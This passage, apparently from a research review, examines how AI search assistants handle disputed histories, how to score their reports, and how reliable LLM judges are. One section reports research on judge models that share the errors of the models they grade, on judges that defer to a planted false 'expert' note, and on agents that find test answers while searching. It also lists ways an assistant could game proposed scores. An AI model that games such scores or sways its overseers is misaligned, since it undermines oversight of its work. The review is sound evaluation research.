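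The researchers also trained two Qwen3 models to think in opposites without being told to, using triples the models had proposed when given that instruction. The training also improved their performance on another task, in which a player puts objects on a machine to learn which ones switch it on, but by less than giving models the instruction directly. The instruction raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on this task from 57% to 86%. On a set of competition maths problems, the trained Qwen3-8B solved 60% within six attempts, up from 33% before training. The larger model's gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

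In all these tasks, the model got reliable feedback on whether a test had worked or an answer was wrong. Research on the institute provides no such feedback, because a large bank balance may have existed even if a search doesn't find one. The models tested are also well behind current ones. The strongest was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Two instructions for a searching assistant

Xiao and Yu tested the idea on a task closer to historical research, their search test in which the user suggests the wrong author. They added one of two instructions to the system prompt of six models. One required the model to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" before answering. The other required it to read at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen.

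The table shows the change in percentage points compared with the same wrong guess without the added sentence. "Opened" means the model read a document supporting the true author.

| Model | Search against: opened | Search against: accuracy | Read both sides: opened | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
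| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |

The wrong guess had lowered Sol's score by 42 points, and searching for evidence against the guess recovered nearly all of them. Telling the models to read both sides helped Sol and Luna about half as much, probably because a model that has seen only one name can comply by reading one source. Sonnet 4.6 had no loss to recover, because the wrong guess had not lowered its score.

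A remedy seems to work only if it addresses the stage at which the model fails. Luna and Sol weren't finding the records, and an instruction about searching fixed most of that. MiniMax read more of the right documents but became less accurate. Its main problem had been naming the wrong author even after reading the true record, so more reading was unlikely to help.

However, Xiao and Yu present this only as a hypothesis, and their own results don't fully fit it. GLM-5 also went wrong mainly after reading the right documents, yet the same one-sentence instruction raised its accuracy by 30 points while barely changing what it opened. That gain exceeds the 21 points GLM-5 had lost to the wrong guess, possibly because the instruction also made it commit more often. It had declined to choose in about a fifth of trials with or without the guess. Qwen3-Next's problem was leaving records unopened,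 yet the instruction to read both sides hardly increased the number it opened. Knowing the stage at which a model fails narrows the choice of remedy, but a developer still has to test the remedy on that model.

Xiao and Yu tried the instructions only when the user's guess was wrong. If the guess is right, the model has to look for evidence against the truth, which could do harm. Suppose that the instruction adds g points of accuracy when the leading answer is wrong and costs h points when it is right, and that the leading answer is wrong in a share w of cases. The instruction helps overall when

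w × g > (1 − w) × h, so w > h / (g + h)

For Qwen3-Next, g is 23. If h were 5, a number invented for illustration, the instruction would help overall if more than 18% of leading answers were wrong. That rate is low for disputed histories, but everyday questions may not reach it.

### Finding the stage that fails

A developer can find an assistant's weak stage by taking over one step at a time. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) did this in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* with two open-weight search agents, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, on about 25 questions that each agent had answered wrongly.

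When the researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. When they put the decisive passage in the prompt, accuracy was 51 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22 points higher for Nemotron than with a neutral passage. Qwen3.5 could evidently use the evidence once it had it. But in 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage, Nemotron searched until it reached its limit and returned no answer. An instruction to keep looking for counter-evidence could make this failure more common.

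In a separate test without search, the researchers supplied passages containing the answer. Nemotron's accuracy dropped by 16 points when the conversation also contained its own earlier, confident wrong answer, while Qwen3.5's didn't change. With some models, it may therefore be better to search for counter-evidence in a new conversation.

Models can also recognise counter-evidence without acting on it. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave models rules about made-up things, then new facts one at a time. After each fact, the model stated whether a claim still held and whether the fact had strengthened or weakened it. On one type of problem, when a fact overturned a claim GPT-5-mini had accepted, the model correctly labelled the fact as weakening the claim 95% of the time but revised its answer correctly only 20% of the time. On problems about categories and their members, it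 handled supporting and opposing facts almost equally well. Step-by-step reasoning nearly eliminated the difference for Qwen3-32B on the first type of problem.

When Sadhu and colleagues had several open-weight models judge the new evidence before answering, most of them got worse at both tasks. Gemma-4-31B's correct labels fell from 97% to 26%. Asking for objections first and a conclusion second is therefore not a safe default. The institute case is harder still, because evidence that weakens the employee's account may not overturn it, and the right response could be a small drop in confidence.

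### Searching once for each account

A developer can also set up paired queries in advance, so that whenever the assistant searches for one account, it runs a matching search for the rival one. An assistant that searches for "institute director forced out 2009" would also search for "institute ran out of money 2009", and would open the same number of pages from each list of results before drawing a conclusion. A third query that names no cause can turn up other explanations.

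This method suits models like Luna that run one-sided searches because they follow the asker's wording. It would probably do little for MiniMax. It gives each account equal attention, but the assistant still has to work out how many witnesses the pages draw on.

STORM, a Stanford University system that drafts Wikipedia-style articles, varies the questions instead. It finds perspectives on the topic in articles on related subjects, then simulates conversations in which a writer with each perspective questions an expert, who answers from web searches. For the institute, the perspectives might include a trustee, an employee and a donor. The donor might ask when the grants stopped, which neither the notice nor the forum post mentions. But the simulated donor has no information beyond what the model and the web pages contain, so its questions can serve as leads but its claims can't count as testimony.

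### Giving each document its own agent

Another approach makes separate copies of a model argue from separate documents. In Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, the method has the name MADAM-RAG and works as follows:

1. Each retrieved document goes to its own agent, which answers the question from that document alone.
2. An aggregator reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
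3. Each agent reads the combined answer and then keeps or revises its own.
4. The process repeats for up to three rounds, or until no agent changes its answer.

MADAM-RAG is meant to ensure that a lone document is considered before the majority outweighs it. On questions where some documents contained false information, it scored 16 to 19 points higher than the same model reading all the documents at once, across the three models tested (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o-mini). On a harder set that mixed ambiguous names, false documents and irrelevant ones, the gain was 2 to 6 points, and no model got more than 34.4% of the questions fully right.

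MADAM-RAG, if applied unchanged to the institute, would assign one agent to the board's notice and six to the employee's story, one each for the post, the wiki article and the four copies. The assistant should first group the pages by original source and then assign one agent to each source. The aggregator would also need different instructions, because in MADAM-RAG it is partly meant to discard misinformation, and here there are no grounds for discarding either account.

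The method did badly when Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, rebuilt it with GPT-5-mini. On 921 ordinary factual questions with no planted falsehoods, the rebuilt system got 56.6% right, compared with 92% for a single call to the same model. In 29.6% of cases it offered competing answers without choosing one, so it often produced a disagreement where a simpler system reported none. It was also slow, taking 259 of the project's 359 computing hours for its three experiments, about eight times the other systems' average per experiment. Running the agents one after another, as the original did, added to the time. Korn warns that the rebuilt version differs from the original, partly because its agents read one another's raw replies instead of a summary.

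Broader research on debate between models gives little reason to use it everywhere. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that debate uses a lot of tokens and time for limited gains. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) reports that every debate method did worse than a single agent in its error-detection tests when both debaters were GPT-4o-mini. Two copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so debate may work better between different models.

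### The analyst's table

Intelligence analysts have a method for this problem called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. *Review of human decision-making during computer security incident analysis* (2019) describes Richards Heuer's book, which teaches the method, as the standard training text for CIA analysts. The analyst makes a table of hypotheses against evidence and marks where they conflict. The method focuses on inconsistency, as *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021) explains. Evidence that fits every hypothesis can't help the analyst choose between them, even if it fits the favoured one well.

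The evidence that the table helps people is weak. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those trained in it skipped some of its steps, and the results on confirmation bias were mixed. The researchers also saw signs that the method could make judgments less consistent.

The nearest test on language models covers 12 analysts' techniques, including the table. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models inconclusive evidence from fields such as accident investigation and asked for hypotheses worth investigating. Another language model compared the hypotheses in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into ratings. Access to the techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by nearly 60, on a scale where the best and worst models were about 360 points apart. Stronger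 models didn't consistently gain more or less than weaker ones. The techniques sometimes did harm by narrowing the set of hypotheses too far. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the table, but it gives reason to doubt that more structure helps every model.

### The institute in a table

The table is still a convenient way to plan a search. For the institute, the assistant would first list the accounts. The money may have run out, as the board announced. The board may have forced the director out and used money as an excuse. Or the money may have run out because a complaint drove donors away. The assistant should also keep a place for an explanation that nobody has suggested yet.

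Next, it works out what each account predicts should exist.

| What to look for | Money ran out | Money was an excuse | Complaint drove donors away | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director left in 2009 | Expected | Expected | Expected | Not worth a search |
| Large balance in the final accounts | Very unlikely | Expected | Very unlikely | Regulator's register |
| Main funder stopped its grants | Expected | Less likely | Expected | Funder's list of grants |
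| Acting director before the closure | Unlikely | Likely | Possible | Archived staff page, local newspaper |

The assistant then searches for each useful item and records every search, including those that fail. Suppose it gets these results.

| Search | Result | What the report can state |
|---|---|---|
| Final accounts | The online register starts in 2012 | The 2009 accounts are not in the online register, but the regulator may have a paper copy |
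| Archived staff page | The archive timed out | Nothing until the assistant tries again |
| Funder's list | The last grant ended in 2008 | The main funder stopped supporting the institute before it closed |

The grant list is some evidence against the idea that money was merely an excuse. Suppose the three accounts start out equally likely, and set aside the unknown fourth. If the chance of seeing no new grants is 0.8 when the money really ran out, for either reason, and 0.4 when money was an excuse, Bayes' rule gives

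P(excuse | no new grants) = 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.8) = 0.2

The excuse account falls from 33% to 20%, and the other two rise to 40% each. These numbers are invented, but any similar ones would show the same pattern. The grant list makes a real shortage of money more likely but doesn't show whether a complaint caused it, so the assistant should not report that the list confirms the board's account.

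A further search should look for evidence that distinguishes the two leading accounts. The date of the complaint would help, since a complaint made after the grants stopped can't have driven that funder away.

### Extra work and invented objections

Even this small table needs at least three searches beyond the ones that found the notice and the post, and each may need several attempts. An assistant can save effort by using the full procedure only when there are signs of trouble. *iMAD* (2025) does this for debates between models. A single agent first answers and criticises its own answer, and the debate starts only if a classifier detects hesitation or conflict. In one comparison this cut token use by about 99%.

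That trigger could easily fail for the institute, because an assistant that has read only the wiki article and its copies will find no conflict. It would be better to count independent witnesses and start the full procedure whenever an important claim rests on only one.

An assistant told to find objections may also produce bad ones. It could present a page about another institute's finances, or its own speculation about the employee's motives, as a reason for doubt. On a settled question, such objections create false balance. The instruction should therefore allow "none found" as an answer and require the assistant to support each objection with a passage that readers can check. Pages that dispute an account need the same check for copying as pages that support it.

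An assistant can't retrieve an unpublished document, whatever its instructions. In *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4 recovered much of its lost accuracy when told to check summaries against records, but those records were available to find. If a board's minutes are in a former treasurer's house, the assistant can at best name the treasurer and draft a letter asking what the board recorded about the director before it voted to close.

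## How to score answers when no agreed account exists

A developer who tells an assistant to look for counter-evidence will want to know whether its reports improve. Developers usually test this by comparing the answers with correct ones, but nobody has a correct answer for why the institute closed.

Like *LiveBrowseComp*, some other tests avoid this problem by leaving disputes out. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a set of 900 research questions, includes only questions with a definitive answer. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* discarded questions so contested that its historians could not define stable marking criteria. A tester who wants to include disputes needs to score answers against something other than an agreed correct answer.

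### Five substitutes for a right answer

| Substitute | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Invented world with a known answer | Whether the assistant finds and uses the decisive record | Whether it would do so with real documents |
| Reference accounts by researchers | Which account a report is closer to | Whether the preferred account is right |
| Expert rubric (a list of points to check) | Whether a report makes the points experts expect | Whether the experts missed something |
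| Coverage of rival accounts | Whether a report omits one side | Whether it gives each side the right weight |
| Reversed wording | Whether the asker's slant changes the answer | Whether a steady answer is right |

Invented worlds give researchers the most control. Xiao and Yu knew the role of every document in their fictional worlds because a program wrote each one from a template. Their search tool always ranked documents the same way, so they could replay any trial. But whoever writes such a program also decides what good evidence looks like, and real evidence is rarely as tidy.

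Reference accounts work best when scholars broadly agree, but Ortu and colleagues treat neither of their two accounts of each event as definitive. In the institute's case, calling the employee's story "revisionist" would mean siding with the board before the test began.

Coverage tests inherit the gaps and errors of their sources. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds trees of related facts from Wikipedia and turns each relation into a marking item. A report's score is the geometric mean of its breadth across the main topics and its depth along chains of related facts, so 80% breadth and 20% depth give √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%. The best of 16 agents scored 57%. If this method were applied to the institute, the wiki article would be the answer key, and a report would earn marks for repeating the article's unsourced claim.

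Where independent public sources exist, the reference answers in *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) record whether the sources agree, whether they diverge, or whether there is only one. Recording this would also help in scoring answers about disputed histories.

A reversal test asks the same question with the wording reversed and compares the answers, so it needs no answer key. *Clash of Languages* (2026) collected pairs of responses for and against a position from 11 models in 16 languages, and graded each pair for even-handedness. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compared paired responses about international conflicts. However, an assistant that always sided with an institution's board would pass a reversal test, because its answers would not change with the wording.

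### Breaking a good answer into points

The dataset in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, called ProHist-Bench, shows how much work a rubric takes. Six historians each wrote 100 questions with reference answers and marking items, drawing on 125 works. A second historian reviewed every question, a third settled disagreements, and two senior historians checked the whole set. The final version has about 27 items per question. A language model marks each item as present or absent, and the score is

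score = max(0, (bonus points earned − penalty points) / all possible bonus points)

Items that require reasoning are worth more points than items that require only recall. None of the 18 models scored above 28.2% on the non-essay questions.

The items most relevant to disputed histories test "viewpoint integration", or whether a model brings together different scholarly views. Most models satisfied 2% to 12% of these items, and the best satisfied 23%. But only 97 items, under 1% of the total, test this, while 59% are about organising facts. A model's overall score is therefore a very poor measure of how it handles disagreement.

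*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains rubrics for deep research reports. It has 101 prompts, about 13% of them on historical analysis, and 2,593 rubric items. One person drafted each prompt and its items, a second revised them with the first, and a third made the final changes. The paper uses "experts" to mean people with a strong science or technology background who were good at designing tasks. They worked on familiar subjects but were not necessarily specialists in them.

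Each item has a weight w from −5 to 5, and a judge gives it a verdict m of 1 (satisfied), 0.5 (partly satisfied) or 0. The score is

S = Σ(w × m) / Σ(positive w)

Here is an invented rubric for a report on the institute.

| Item | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both accounts of the closure | +5 | 1 | 5 |
| Traces the employee's account to one anonymous post | +4 | 0.5 | 2 |
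| Mentions that the minutes are missing | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| States either account as settled fact | −5 | 1 | −5 |

The report scores 2/12 (17%). Without the last item, it would score 7/12 (58%). So a rubric still depends on somebody's judgment about what matters, but other people can inspect that judgment before the test starts.

Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7%, OpenAI's product 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. The products most often failed on implicit requirements, which are points a well-informed person would expect even though the prompt didn't ask for them. For example, someone who asks why the institute closed is unlikely to ask where the wiki got its claim, so identifying the source would be an implicit requirement.

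### How well language models mark reports

Grading thousands of items by hand is slow, so most of these tests use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Researchers check these judges against human graders in several ways, and the resulting figures aren't interchangeable.

A correlation measures whether an AI judge's scores rise and fall with people's, and it can be high even if the judge scores every answer too generously. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* compared six candidate judges with historians on 50 answers and chose DeepSeek-R1, which had an average correlation of 0.77. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the 18 models tested and came second on the non-essay questions, so it may have favoured its own answers. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used a more political task, placing 100 responses on a left–right scale, and found a correlation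 of 0.63 between the average of three judges and the average of three people. The researchers deliberately chose the condition in which the judges agreed least.

Sharma and colleagues used macro F1 to measure how closely the judges' verdicts matched people's. For each possible verdict, it combines how often people agreed when a judge gave that verdict with how often the judge gave it when people did. The results are averaged across verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. The judges scored 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity, although adding any third verdict also makes matching harder.

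Judges do better with narrow questions. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) found that judges who gave a report one overall rating agreed with people less than 60% of the time. They often decided a report was good and then stopped looking for errors. Agreement was 98% when judges used a checklist for presentation and 82% when they counted factual and logical inconsistencies.

The wording of the items matters too. In *ResearchRubrics*, adding short examples to the items raised macro F1 by 1 to 3 points with two verdicts, but having a language model expand the items lowered it by 19 to 22 points.

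Disputed subjects are harder to judge. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), three judges rated the political stance of responses. On one set of prompts, their agreement was 0.91 overall but 0.60 on Russia and Ukraine, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Judges can also agree with one another and share a slant. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had three judges score a left-leaning text, a right-leaning text and a balanced one. Their average scores were +50, −62 and +16. The judges hardly differed on the balanced text, and they placed it somewhat to the left.

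The choice of judge can even reverse a ranking. When Ortu and colleagues asked models for revisionist history, GPT-5 nano, used as a judge, classed 72% of GPT-4.1-mini's responses and 95% of Qwen3-32B's as non-factual. With Gemma 3 as the judge, GPT-4.1-mini did worse than Qwen3-32B, at 90% to 80%.

Ortu and colleagues also had five people mark 30 responses. The people agreed with one another at 0.56, while the judges' majority verdict agreed with the people's majority verdict at 0.72. The researchers take this as support for using judges, but it is weaker than it looks because 30 responses are few, and taking a majority removes some of the individual disagreement that lowers the 0.56 figure.

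### When the judge shares the mistake

A judge model may accept an error because it would have made the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. If an assistant and its judge were both trained on the wiki article, both may treat the forced departure as common knowledge.

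Giving a judge a reference answer doesn't always help. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and checked whether judges still marked by the reference. On science questions with plausible wrong references, marking accuracy fell from 99% to 77% for GPT-4o, but only to 98% from 99% for GPT-5. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that the problem may grow in stronger models, because GPT-5.2 did badly on other tasks when a text contradicted its training. But its small test of judging used GPT-4o, so Lee and colleagues' GPT-5 result is better evidence about judges.

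Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n is 2.18, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they still differed from the majority of 100 human annotators 9% of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors. This is the same mistake as counting copies of the wiki article as witnesses.

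A judge that can investigate can still be swayed by suggestion. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges tools to check other agents' work by, for example, running code and querying databases. They then added a false note that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Depending on the judge and the task, the note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it. In most of these cases, the two Claude judges investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

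Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to ignore earlier reviews cut the share of correct verdicts it reversed from 18% to 5%, but also cut the share of wrong verdicts it corrected from 30% to 12%. For a disputed history, it would be safer not to show the judge anyone's overall opinion of the report.

Testers can measure some of these biases. In *Clash of Languages*, the judge Gemini 3 Flash graded its own responses slightly less favourably than two other judges did, so self-preference did not inflate its results. *Poli-Bias* hid the countries' names from its judge and found that the scores barely changed.

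### Answers that leak during the test

An assistant with web access may find the test itself while searching. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of leak: a page about the test, a page with the question's text or source, and a page with both the question and its answer.

Researchers checked six medical tests, mainly with Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent. On one older test, the agent found explicit answers to about a quarter of the questions. Its average accuracy on this test rose from 19% just before it found such an answer to 79% just after.

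The paper puts the effect of leaks on overall scores at up to 4%, on a set of 149 hard questions. That figure is doubtful because, by the paper's own counts, the agent found explicit answers to only three of the questions, which could add at most two percentage points. Leaks can also be common without having much effect. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the answers to 60 of 100 questions, but scored 99% with search and 97% without.

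The researchers recommend closed document collections, full search logs and restricted access to test questions. A test of disputed histories needs these even more than a medical test does, because if historians published a careful dossier on the institute, it would probably become the best page on the subject and fill the data void the test was meant to study.

### A proposed test for disputed histories

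No published test seems to score the whole task. *HistoricalMisinfo*, the dataset from Ortu and colleagues, is probably the closest, but it doesn't involve search and treats one account of each event as factual. The proposal below combines published designs, and nobody has run it.

Historians would first choose real disputes inside institutions and compile a dossier on each. Each would contain the surviving documents and web pages, a record of which pages copied which, the rival accounts, and the best evidence for each account. Two historians would work separately and record where they disagree. The assistant would search a closed collection containing the documents and pages but not the historians' notes.

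Many of the disputes should be ones that a single document settles, such as minutes from a private archive. Testers would present each dispute both with and without the document. The assistant should name the cause when it has the document and otherwise decline to choose. Testers would first ask the question without any documents to check that the model hasn't already learned the answer.

Every question would come in two opposite wordings, like the two about the institute. Four separate scores would then describe each report.

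| Score | What it measures | How an assistant could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Share of key claims for which the report gives the right number of independent sources | Call every claim single-sourced |
| Coverage | Share of the rival accounts that the report gives, with the best evidence for each | Include every rumour |
| Support | Share of cited sentences that claim no more than the page does | Cite only trivial statements |
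| Abstention | How often the report declines without the key document, and how often it answers correctly with it | Always decline, if testers report only the first rate |

The lineage score builds on the source counts that Jiao and colleagues asked models for, and the abstention score builds on the paired cases from Min and colleagues. The support score uses the same idea as DeepTRACE's citation accuracy, with a stricter check for exaggeration.

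Testers shouldn't average the four scores. Suppose a report states only that "the board forced the director out" and cites the wiki article, which makes the same claim. It scores 100% for support, 50% for coverage, and 0% for lineage and abstention. The average of 38% would hide that the report's only strength is an accurate link.

Language models could mark narrow items, such as whether the report identifies the board's notice as an interested party's statement. Their input should not show which wording the assistant received, and historians should mark a sample of the same reports by hand.

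### How many questions the test would need

Suppose an assistant backs different accounts under the two wordings in 15 of 100 question pairs. If the pairs are independent, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 100) = 0.07

so the true rate is probably between 8% and 22%. Halving the margin would take 400 pairs. If a second assistant reversed itself in 25 of 100 different pairs, the gap of 10 points would have a margin of about 11, too wide to show which assistant is steadier. Giving both assistants the same pairs would usually make the comparison more precise.

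Several questions about one dispute provide less information than the same number about different disputes, because an assistant misled by one question will often be misled by the next. Kohli's formula for judges also applies here. If the 100 pairs come from 20 disputes with five pairs each, and results within a dispute have a correlation of 0.3, they provide as much information as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 45, independent pairs. The range then widens to roughly 5% to 25%.

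Answers can reverse by chance, so testers should run each wording at least twice and compare how often answers reverse between opposite wordings with how often they reverse between identical ones.

The main demand would be on the historians' time. *ResearchRubrics* took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per prompt. At that rate, 100 dossiers would take one historian well over a year of full-time work, not counting the second historian's time or any archive visits.
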